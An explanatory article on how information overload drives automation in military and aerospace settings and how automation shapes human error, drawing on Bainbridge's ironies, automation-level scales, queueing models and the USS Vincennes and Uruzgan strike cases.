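# Information overload, automation and human error in military and aerospace systems

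## The argument in two steps, and the terms it uses

Military and aerospace operators act mostly on information that machines have gathered for them. An air defence officer sees aircraft as symbols on a radar display, an analyst sees the ground through a drone's camera, and an airline pilot in cloud has only the instruments. Information overload occurs when this information arrives faster than people can read it and act on it. Armed forces, airlines and space agencies have responded by automating more of the work, but operators of automated systems still make errors, including some that only the automation makes possible. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined both developments since the 1940s.

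A common argument links information overload, automation and human error in two steps. The first is that information grows faster than operators' capacity to handle it, so organisations automate. The second is that automation is itself a cause of human error. Either step could be true without the other. Overload could lead organisations to automate without automation causing errors, and overload would then be a problem with a known solution. Automation could also cause errors in a control room that an air force had automated only to save on salaries, and those errors would matter just as much.

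The overload claim needs evidence that operators receive more information than they can handle and that organisations automate for this reason. The evidence on motive is mixed. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the American government on space systems, lists four pressures towards automation in its slides *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020): the volume and rate of information, new missions and tactics, forecasts of fewer and less experienced staff, and jobs in which one person controls several vehicles. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, name information overload first among ten problems for operators in network-centric warfare, which links sensors, weapons and commanders through shared data networks. Overload is thus a real motive for automation, along with the wish to run systems with fewer people.

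The claim about error can be read modestly, to mean that automation brings new kinds of error, or ambitiously, to mean that the new errors outweigh those it removes. The Aerospace Corporation supports the modest reading. It says that automation has eliminated some sources of error and introduced others, and that in some cases it has removed small errors while creating opportunities for large ones. Similarly, a review by MITRE, an American research organisation, reports that in 1987 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener identified workload and fatigue as the critical problems of systems without automation, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill as those of fully automated systems. Neither source shows whether the new problems outweigh the ones automation removes. Falling accident rates would be evidence against the ambitious reading but not the modest one.

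### Operator, automation and supervisory control

An operator is the person who runs or supervises a system, such as a pilot, controller, analyst, watch officer or member of a weapons crew. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a definition of automation as any device or system that does, partly or fully, what a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. This deliberately wide definition covers both an autopilot and a filter that removes echoes of birds and rain from a radar screen before anyone looks at it. It also covers decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends an action while a person still formally makes the decision.

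In supervisory control, automation does the moving, steering or sorting, while the operator sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Wickens, Hollands, Banbury and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit the concept to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and the machines that might replace them were clumsy under direct remote control. In laboratory work of the same period, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, save the routine and start it later with one button. The operator then chose the routine, watched the arm, and took over or pressed stop if it went wrong.

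A list published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. An airline pilot does all six on an ordinary flight, though only intervening resembles manual flying. The pilot chooses a route, enters it into the flight computer, watches the aircraft follow it, works out why a turn came early, disconnects the autopilot if necessary, and remembers the episode for next time.

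### Four stages and ten levels

The terms "automated" and "manual" are too coarse to describe most real systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

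Suppose that an unknown aircraft approaches a defended coast.

In the first stage, the system acquires information. Radar measures the aircraft's position, height and speed, and a radio interrogator sends a signal that triggers the aircraft's transponder to transmit a code. An operator can point the antenna and note the readings by hand, or a computer can automatically steer the radar, discard clutter and update the track.

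Analysis turns the readings into a judgement about what the aircraft is. An operator might compare the track with civil flight plans and known air routes, consider the missing transponder reply, and estimate where the aircraft will be in five minutes. Software can do the same and attach a label such as "probably hostile".

The officer in charge then chooses whether to keep watching, call the aircraft by radio, send a fighter to look at it, or fire. Software can rank these options or pick one.

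The last stage is execution: someone, or something, transmits the radio warning, orders the fighter into the air or launches the missile.

The stages describe which part of the task the machine does. The usual measure of how much authority it has is the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in their 1978 report. The table follows The Aerospace Corporation's wording of the scale and applies it to choosing a response to the unknown aircraft.

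| Level | What the computer does | The unknown aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator performs the whole task | The officer works out the response alone |
| 2 | Offers options | The screen lists watching, calling, sending a fighter and firing |
| 3 | Offers options and suggests one | The same list appears with "send a fighter" marked |
| 4 | Selects an action; the operator chooses whether to perform it | The screen shows "send a fighter"; the officer gives the order or does not |
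| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the operator approves | The officer presses a key and the system sends the order |
| 6 | Selects an action and performs it unless the operator stops it in time | The order goes out after twenty seconds unless the officer cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The officer learns that a fighter has taken off |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator if asked | The officer learns of the fighter by inquiring |
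| 9 | Acts, and decides what information the operator receives | The officer sees what the software selects |
| 10 | Acts, and decides what information the operator receives, if any | The officer may learn nothing |

An operator who does not respond, whether distracted or undecided, blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts in every case, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out.

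The degree of automation combines stages and levels to describe how much of the task the machine does, counting both its authority and how late a stage it reaches. Designers who apply the ten-level scale only to decisions can miss automation at earlier stages. For example, an air defence system may leave the choice to fire wholly with the officer, at level 1, but fully automate the analysis. The officer then decides whether to fire at an aircraft that software has already labelled hostile. If the label is wrong, the officer's full authority over the last two stages can prevent a mistaken attack only if the officer has the time and data to question the label.

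The framework is useful as a vocabulary but has a weaker record as a theory that predicts how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They accept that the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observation is frustrating, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. An engineer who knows that a system is at level 5 or level 7 therefore knows who may act, but not how well the operator will cope.

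### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the error claim comes from industry. Investigators found operator errors among the causes of the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems in order to eliminate human error. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation would not eliminate it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote chiefly about process plants but drew some examples from the flight deck. Strauch reports that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper by November 2016.

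Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. She began with the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and tries to design the operator out. Designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of operating problems. A mistaken assumption in the control software stays there until conditions expose it, and then the operator has to deal with it. Bainbridge could offer no figures for this. She wrote that people who had collected data on designer errors were reluctant to publish it because some errors are easier to report than others and experts disagree about where an error began.

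Such a designer still leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Since the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the abilities of people and machines in 1951, engineers had tried to give each the tasks it did better. Bainbridge writes that in practice automation can leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. It can also make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

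Operators of an automated system usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring experiments with modern systems have since refined that claim. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm has stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

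Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task", and this would be so even if attention never lapsed. An organisation installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, no one can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and that judgement is a poor test if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

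The conclusion is strongest where the operator cannot check the result independently. A pilot can notice that the aircraft is descending when it should be level without redoing the autopilot's calculations. An officer looking at a label on a radar track has no such check, because nobody in the room can see what the aircraft really is.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that automation gives them little chance to practise. Bainbridge distinguished manual skill from the knowledge needed for diagnosis. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The judgement of how much to adjust and when fades without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a novice. After taking over, that operator cannot easily tell whether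 an odd response comes from a system fault or a clumsy correction, and the extra corrections add to the workload. This happens when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than usual.

Diagnostic knowledge suffers in a similar way, since people retrieve most easily what they use often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the effect. There is also the matter of the moment. An operator in active control carries a running picture of what the process is doing and will do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build this picture before their shift. Someone who must take over from automation within seconds has no such half hour. She worried, too, that the first generation of automated plants was living off the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills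 that later operators could not be expected to have. (Later research on skill loss belongs mostly to aviation.)

The job itself may be a poor one, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities needed to handle the responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to attend the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

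Bainbridge offers a chain of reasoning supported by scattered studies, and does not measure error rates before and after automation. Her argument still applies to aircraft with some force, because an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, whereas operators can often protect a plant by shutting it down. She recommended automatic shutdown where this was simple and cheap. She nonetheless considered reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds, and cited a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single simple control task, but an autopilot gave better results in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her argument supports the modest reading of the error claim but cannot establish the ambitious one.

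### The dispute over "human error"

In accident investigation, "human error" usually means an action or omission by someone in the system that departed from what the situation or procedures required and helped cause the accident. Investigators make this judgement knowing the outcome, which the operator did not know at the time. The term does not necessarily imply blame, although newspapers, courts and employers often assume it does.

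David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who research safety in complex systems, object that the label "operator error" often refers to the last person to touch a badly designed system. The officer who orders fire on an airliner has plainly made the final mistake. But if software had marked the airliner hostile, and the display gave no hint that the data were doubtful, the label identifies that mistake and explains little about why it happened. In their view, an investigator who finds an error should then begin asking what led to it.

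*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) makes this point with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal accidents. Its designers had added software to make the aircraft behave more like earlier 737s for certification, and the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no extra training. The manufacturer told pilots and airlines about the software only after the first accident, in October 2018. When the software pushed the nose down on that flight, the crew had to handle a failure in a system they had never heard of. A list of the pilots' errors would omit the decisions that put them in that position.

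Hollnagel and Dekker conclude more broadly that human factors has wrongly treated the variability of human performance as a defect, when it fills the gaps between how designers imagine work and how people do it. They cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams, who had to invent an elaborate set-up routine, which they performed before each heart operation, so that new monitors would show blood pressure in a usable form. Accident reports do not record repairs of this kind, so a count of errors includes the occasions when operators failed to make up for a poor design but not those when they succeeded.

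Earlier writers had already reached part of this position. Strauch, who retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator, credits the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Jens Rasmussen with recognising that accidents such as Three Mile Island resulted from the systems operators had to work with, not from "bad" operators. According to The Aerospace Corporation's summary, the psychologist James Reason held that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor.

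Reason's formulation also shows how the objection can go too far. Designers have the same excuses as operators, since they work under deadlines, with incomplete knowledge and with tools that someone else made. If investigators always excuse the operator because of the design, they must also excuse the designer because of management, and they never reach anything that anyone can change. They still need to say which action went wrong, at which display and on what information, because that is how they find the faulty display. Woods and Dekker's objection is a reason to look beyond the operator's action, but not to leave it out.

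This disagreement affects how the error claim can be tested. If automation causes human error, then an operator's mistake has a cause in the design, which is half of what Woods and Dekker maintain. The share of accidents attributed to human error cannot confirm or refute the claim, because a crew misled by its autopilot and a crew that ignored a working one can both be recorded under "pilot error". Only the details of each case, or an experiment that varies the automation and holds the task constant, can distinguish the two.

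## Why operators receive more information than they can handle

### How the data grew

Sensors record continuously, while the people who read their output work in shifts and can look at only one thing at a time. The New York Times reported in January 2010 that US Air Force drones had collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in the previous year, nearly three times as much as in 2007. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*, Cook (2021), a Canadian air force colonel, gathers other estimates of the excess in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data. Cook writes that the American defence department increased its spending on ISR systems sixfold between 2001 and 2012. In 2008, a scientific board advising the American intelligence agencies acknowledged that their analysts could not handle all the data and that much of it was never reviewed.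 In a 2014 study for the US Navy, the RAND Corporation estimated that analysts had access to as little as 5 percent of ISR data. Robert Cardillo, who became director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that year, later said that the agency would need 8 million more analysts to examine the video it expected over the next two decades.

These numbers measure different things. Twenty-four years of video is about 210,000 hours, which about 120 full-time analysts could watch once in a year, and an air force can find that many people. The work takes more time than viewing alone because analysts must also identify what they see, compare it with earlier footage and report it. Popular Science's *The Navy doesn't know what to do with all its drone data* notes that surveillance over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes occupied dozens of analysts. Cardillo's 8 million assumes that people will examine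 all the video by current methods, so it shows how far collection exceeds staffing but isn't a realistic hiring target. RAND's 5 percent concerns access, which is limited partly by the difficulty of transmitting data. Chris Cleary, then the Navy's principal cyber adviser, said that the service was "really struggling" to decide which data to send over the limited links between ships and satellites.

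Overload in the stricter sense happens to a person at a console. Unwatched video does not overload anyone, although it may contain something the organisation needed to know. NASA has estimated that the average airliner of the mid-1970s had more than a hundred cockpit instruments and controls. Engineers then built the "glass cockpit", which shows much of the same data on a few electronic screens and lets the crew call up what they need. This made the panel less crowded without reducing what the aircraft's sensors measured.

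Satellite operators face a newer version of the problem. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) reports that a single American military squadron was monitoring more than 3,200 active satellites. According to the European Space Agency, operators receive hundreds of collision alerts a week for a typical satellite in low orbit, and about two still need an analyst's attention after software has processed them. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres by its Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2025, or more than one every two minutes. The satellites carry these out autonomously, and operators probably could not have planned each one by hand.

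Yet Heinrich and colleagues also describe satellite operators who spend whole shifts on routine checks and risk boredom. Overload in a control room often comes in bursts. They cite the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. An average over the whole shift would have hidden this burst. The system classed 87 percent of the alarms as high priority, whereas an industry guideline recommends 5 percent, so the labels gave operators almost no help in choosing where to start.

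### Attention, memory and time

Psychologists divide people's capacity to process information in several ways, but three limits matter most at a console.

In experiments in 1953, Colin Cherry found that a listener who follows one voice can usually report little of what a second voice was saying. In a control room, an operator may have one conversation in each ear and a third with the person in the next seat. Visual attention has a similar limit, since an operator must look away from one display to read another.

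The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, has room for only about four unrelated items. Experts can remember more by grouping items into familiar patterns, so a controller may remember "two aircraft converging" instead of two positions, two headings and two heights. The limit still matters when a display shows only current values. To tell whether an aircraft is climbing, an operator must then remember its previous height, and an interruption of a few seconds may be enough to make them forget it.

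Each item also takes time, because an operator has to notice it, read it, relate it to what is already known, decide what it means and usually report it. A clear display and good training make these steps faster but do not eliminate them. The operator's load therefore depends on both the number of items and how long each one takes.

### Utilisation and the growth of queues

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time spent on tasks. For a steady stream of work, it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time. If an analyst receives 20 reports an hour and needs an average of 2.5 minutes for each, the work takes 50 minutes an hour and utilisation is 83 percent. The analyst can still fall far behind, despite having an average of ten spare minutes an hour.

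That would be true if the reports came exactly three minutes apart and all took the same time. Real reports bunch together, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random, handling times vary widely around their mean, and one person takes the items in order. The mean time from an item's arrival to its completion is then the handling time divided by the unused share of the operator's time:

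mean time to completion = handling time / (1 − utilisation)

At 20 reports an hour, this gives a mean time of 2.5 minutes divided by one-sixth, or 15 minutes. The average report waits 12.5 minutes, and the analyst then spends 2.5 minutes on it. At 23 reports an hour, the mean time rises to an hour.

| Reports per hour | Utilisation | Mean time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 5 minutes |
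| 18 | 75% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 22 | 92% | 30 minutes |
| 23 | 96% | 60 minutes |

When the load rises from 20 to 23 reports an hour, the work increases by 15 percent and the delay by 300 percent. At 24 an hour the analyst has no slack, and the backlog never settles at a stable size. A warning that must reach a pilot within ten minutes may therefore arrive too late to be useful even when the load is well below 24 an hour.

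The model overstates some delays. If every report took exactly 2.5 minutes, the mean delays at 20 and 23 reports an hour would be about 9 and 31 minutes. The figures also apply only if the load lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which can take many hours near full utilisation. Unlike the server in the model, people take urgent items first, work faster or drop items, so overload may lead to careless or missing work while the queue looks short.

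Experiments suggest that performance drops well before utilisation reaches 100 percent. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to new targets. Operators who controlled 16 missiles performed significantly worse and had poorer situation awareness (knowledge of what was happening and what would follow) than those who controlled 8 or 12. This held whether targets arrived slowly or quickly, so the number of missiles was itself a burden. Studies of air traffic controllers showed a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. In their 2007 journal article on the missile experiment, Cummings and the engineer Stephanie Guerlain proposed that performance declines significantly above 70 percent utilisation. For the analyst with 2.5-minute reports, that would be about 17 reports an hour.

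Seventy percent utilisation is a reasonable planning figure, but the evidence for it is fairly narrow. Utilisation counts only time spent on observable tasks, so an operator who is thinking about a problem or scanning for the next one may count as idle. Cummings and colleagues say that the saturation point depends on the task, the level of automation, the tempo, and the operator's training and experience. An organisation would therefore need to retest the limit of 16 missiles before applying it to drones.

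Better software often shortens handling time, but this lowers utilisation only if the arrival rate stays the same. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* (Marlin, 2018), a US Army student monograph, quotes John Gannon, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council. He recalled that technology, which was expected to save labour, made analysts more efficient but also made their customers more demanding and the workload heavier.

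### How many vehicles one person can control

Planners who want one operator to run several drones need a version of the same calculation. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed one in 2003 and called the result fan-out. It uses neglect time, for which a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which the operator needs to set it up for the next such period:

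fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of instructions, the operator can serve nine other drones in the meantime, so the fan-out is ten. Fan-out rises when more capable automation lengthens the neglect time or a clearer interface shortens the interaction.

An operator controlling ten drones that each need one minute of attention in every ten has no spare time. Fan-out is therefore the number of vehicles at 100 percent utilisation, and an operator can handle that many only if each vehicle needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. At 70 percent utilisation, the same operator would control seven drones.

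Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula in 2008 by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what it has been doing, while others are ahead of it in the queue, and while the operator has not noticed that it needs anything:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Suppose the drone in the example waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 90 seconds before the operator notices it. The denominator rises from one minute to three, and fan-out falls from ten to four. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67 percent. The largest source of delay was operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator intervened only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

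An organisation that counts only hands-on time will therefore assign too many vehicles to each operator. The corrected formula still assumes that the vehicles are interchangeable and that a problem with one does not affect the others, which is rarely true when they share a target or airspace.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship had Aegis, a combat system of radars, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, second by second, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

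At 10:13 local time, the Vincennes and a smaller warship opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The airliner took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 10:17, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes's radar picked it up in the same minute, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator classed it as "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule on his console.

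At 10:20 this supervisor reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting only a civilian code, and the ship's main system recorded only that code. The supervisor had selected the aircraft on a separate interrogator, whose range setting did not follow a moving target automatically. The setting had stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds, and Fogarty thought the interrogator could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the senior officers shared.

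In that same minute, a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. At 10:21 the officer in charge of air defence told the regional commander that the ship would engage the fighter at 20 miles unless it turned away. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this and held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but Fogarty judged that the airline pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the civilian emergency frequency.

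From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the senior officers, announced the aircraft's range in every gap on the internal voice circuit. He soon added that it was losing height. In fact, it had climbed continuously since take-off, and his own console displayed its height. According to the tapes, it was at 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles. The air defence officer passed the report of a descent to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made it. The ship fired at 10:24 and hit the airliner eight miles away, about seven minutes after first detecting it.

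The sensors and computers had supplied the correct altitude, and it was available to several people. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry explains why the crew did not act on it. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so an officer had to look down at a console and read a number. So many stations had joined the voice circuit that messages were hard to get through. The air defence officer was also the ship's radio talker for both the sea and air battles, which Fogarty found had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft for himself. Rogers was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat, and had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

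Overload does not fully explain why the coordinator reported a descent while his console showed a climb. Fogarty suggested that he might have called out ranges, which were falling, and that others heard them as altitudes, or that he confused the two figures himself. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person unconsciously distorts evidence to fit an event they already expect. The crew had been warned of an attack over the holiday weekend and had an F-14 label on the screen. Stress and lack of time would make either error more likely, but both errors could occur without a large volume of data.

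The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. General George Crist, the regional commander-in-chief, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, this one had answered no warnings, and the captain was running out of time. If Crowe was right, even a perfect display might not have saved the airliner.

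USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away that was not firing at the gunboats, provides some evidence for the opposite view. Its captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and would have passed the Sides at a distance. But it does show that an experienced officer could reach the right judgement from similar data when he had less to do.

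### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Time pressure was less extreme in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, where a drone crew watched a convoy for several hours before an American air strike on it. American special forces and Afghan soldiers were operating near the village of Khod when a Predator drone, flown from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, found three vehicles on a main road. The vehicles were about seven miles from the ground force, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

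The special forces took the vehicles for a Taliban unit that was trying to get around their position. As the drone followed the convoy, observers saw two children near the vehicles. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that Major General Timothy McHale's military investigation found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. Command posts that should have checked the information did not give the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed. He ordered an attack, and helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12.

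The command's summary lists shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. Information overload became a prominent explanation in January 2011, when The New York Times reported that Air Force and Army officials now regarded it as an underlying cause. The crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of radio and text-message exchanges with analysts and troops. On this account, the reports of children were a few lines among the many messages that the crew had to read, answer and pass on while keeping a camera on moving vehicles.

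Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, interprets the operation differently, based on transcripts of what the American personnel said to one another during it. In his account, they had already decided that a strike was desirable, and they worked together to make it count as justifiable under the rules. Information about children or weapons then mattered because of how it affected the legal justification for a strike. A crew in this position might play down a report of a child even with ample time to think about it.

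The direction of the errors does not settle which of these readings is right. Overload might make a crew drop messages at random, but it can also produce one-sided errors like those McHale describes, in which the crew played down messages that pointed to civilians. Cummings and colleagues describe how the operators at Three Mile Island, facing hundreds of alarms, coped by concentrating on a few wrong hypotheses and ignoring what did not fit. Holding on to an explanation is an easy way to handle too many items. The Uruzgan evidence is therefore compatible with overload, with a prior wish to strike, and with both at once, so it is weak support for the claim that fewer messages would have prevented the attack.

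### Whether volume is the problem

In both cases, someone had the information that might have changed the decision. This fits the argument in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002) that overload is chiefly a difficulty in finding what data mean. The article developed from a report of the same title for the US Air Force (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998), which distinguishes three diagnoses of overload and gives the remedy each suggests.

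One explanation for information overload is clutter: the screen shows too much, so designers should show less. Another is a workload bottleneck, in which a person has too much to analyse in the time available, so a machine should do some of the work or help with it. Woods and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that people cannot find the significance of data when nobody knows beforehand which data will be informative. The same reading may be trivial or decisive depending on what else has changed, so a filter with fixed rules will sometimes remove data that mattered.

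The main illustration is a computer printout from an Ohio radio telescope in 1977. It has fifty columns, one for each radio channel, and a new row for every twelve seconds. Blanks and low digits are background noise, and letters stand for signals too strong for a single digit. To most people the page is meaningless. The astronomer Jerry Ehman saw the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" beside it. The signal's rise and fall matched what a fixed point in the sky would produce as the Earth's rotation carried the telescope past it. Ehman had as much data in front of him as any other reader would have had, but he knew what normal noise looked like, and the layout let him see the pattern in successive readings.

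Woods and colleagues express the lesson as "organisation precedes selectivity". People can pick out what is important only once the data have some structure, so designers should show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in a particular kind of work. On this view, too much data can still do harm. They quote a flight controller who said that when lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft and every alarm light came on, the lights "were absolutely no help at all". Each light indicated a condition, but he could not tell from them which condition had caused the others.

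The Vincennes incident supports this diagnosis better than it supports clutter as the explanation. The officers needed to see Flight 655's altitude beside its symbol, preferably with the direction of change, so that nobody had to remember an earlier number to know it was climbing. Removing other aircraft from the screens would not have given them that information. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the Navy to examine adding an "ascending" or "descending" indication as well. Both proposals add information to the display. The diagnosis explains less about Uruzgan, because people hardly need a better display to recognize that a child near a vehicle is significant.

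Context also cannot replace time. Even with better context, Rogers would have had less than four minutes, with a gun battle in progress. The queueing model helps connect the two accounts, because context works largely by reducing handling time. If a better layout lets the analyst who receives 20 reports an hour understand each one in 1.5 minutes instead of 2.5, utilisation falls from 83 to 50 percent and the mean time to completion falls from 15 minutes to 3, even though the amount of information is unchanged.

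The figures on terabytes, video hours and alerts show that nobody can read everything, which is a good reason to automate some of the reading. But they do not show that the operator at the console suffers from the volume, or that a machine that reduces it will help. If the operator lacks context, a filter may make the problem worse by removing the neighbouring data that gave an item its meaning. A display that keeps those data together may help more, with less automation.

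To design such a display, engineers need some idea of which relationships will matter. They have that knowledge for an aircraft's height or a reactor's coolant, because physics limits what can happen. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that designing for intelligence analysts, who monitor people and organisations, is harder. Nobody has an equally definite model of how a militia or a government behaves, and the people being watched may be trying to mislead the analyst. Designers therefore know least about how to arrange data for intelligence analysts, who have the largest excess of it.

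## How automation takes over the excess, and why the relief is partial

When operators cannot keep up with the information they receive, their organisation can collect less of it, employ more people, improve the displays or automate part of the work. Most organisations choose automation, sometimes because nothing else would be fast enough and sometimes without seriously trying the alternatives.

### Collecting less, hiring more and displaying better

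Collecting less would shorten the queue immediately, but commanders seldom want that because analysts can go back to unwatched video after an attack.

Asking a narrower question makes automation more practical. *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems* (Schaffner, 2016) contrasts an operation meant to find out "what's going on" at a place with one meant to find out whether a vehicle is there. The second question needs little data, and a simple detector may answer it. Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, adds that collecting more data makes automation harder unless it also improves understanding of the problem. An air force that plans to collect everything and sort it with software therefore makes automation harder.

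Task Force 714, an American special operations force that hunted al-Qaeda's cells in Iraq, carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. The raids brought in masses of documents, phones and hard drives, and the task force called in many more analysts to read them. Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, writing for the Modern War Institute when Clarke led US Special Operations Command, call this unsustainable in the long run. Staffing one seat around the clock is expensive because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

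Better displays help operators understand each item faster, as showing altitude on the large screens might have done aboard the Vincennes. They help less with hours of uneventful drone video, because someone still has to watch it.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists new procedures, better training and more careful staff selection as possible ways to improve safety besides automation. It also discusses "free flight", in which pilots choose their own routes and take over some of the controller's responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. The council supported some further automation but rejected the idea that a technology's availability is in itself a reason to install it.

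### Why automation usually wins

The cost of staff was one reason the Pentagon started Project Maven, which applies artificial intelligence to drone video. AIwire's *Algorithms at War* quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a senior defence intelligence official, who said in 2017 that analysts were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. Pentagon leaders had concluded that adding analysts would not solve the problem.

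Speed is a stronger reason, because in some tasks no number of people would be enough. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away would arrive in about 83 seconds. If an officer needs 20 seconds to judge and approve each interception, dealing with five missiles arriving together would take 100 seconds. More officers could share the work, but they would spend some of the available time agreeing who was handling which missile. Schaffner quotes the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who found in 2015 that armed forces had used automatic engagement, with a person only supervising, for defensive situations of this kind.

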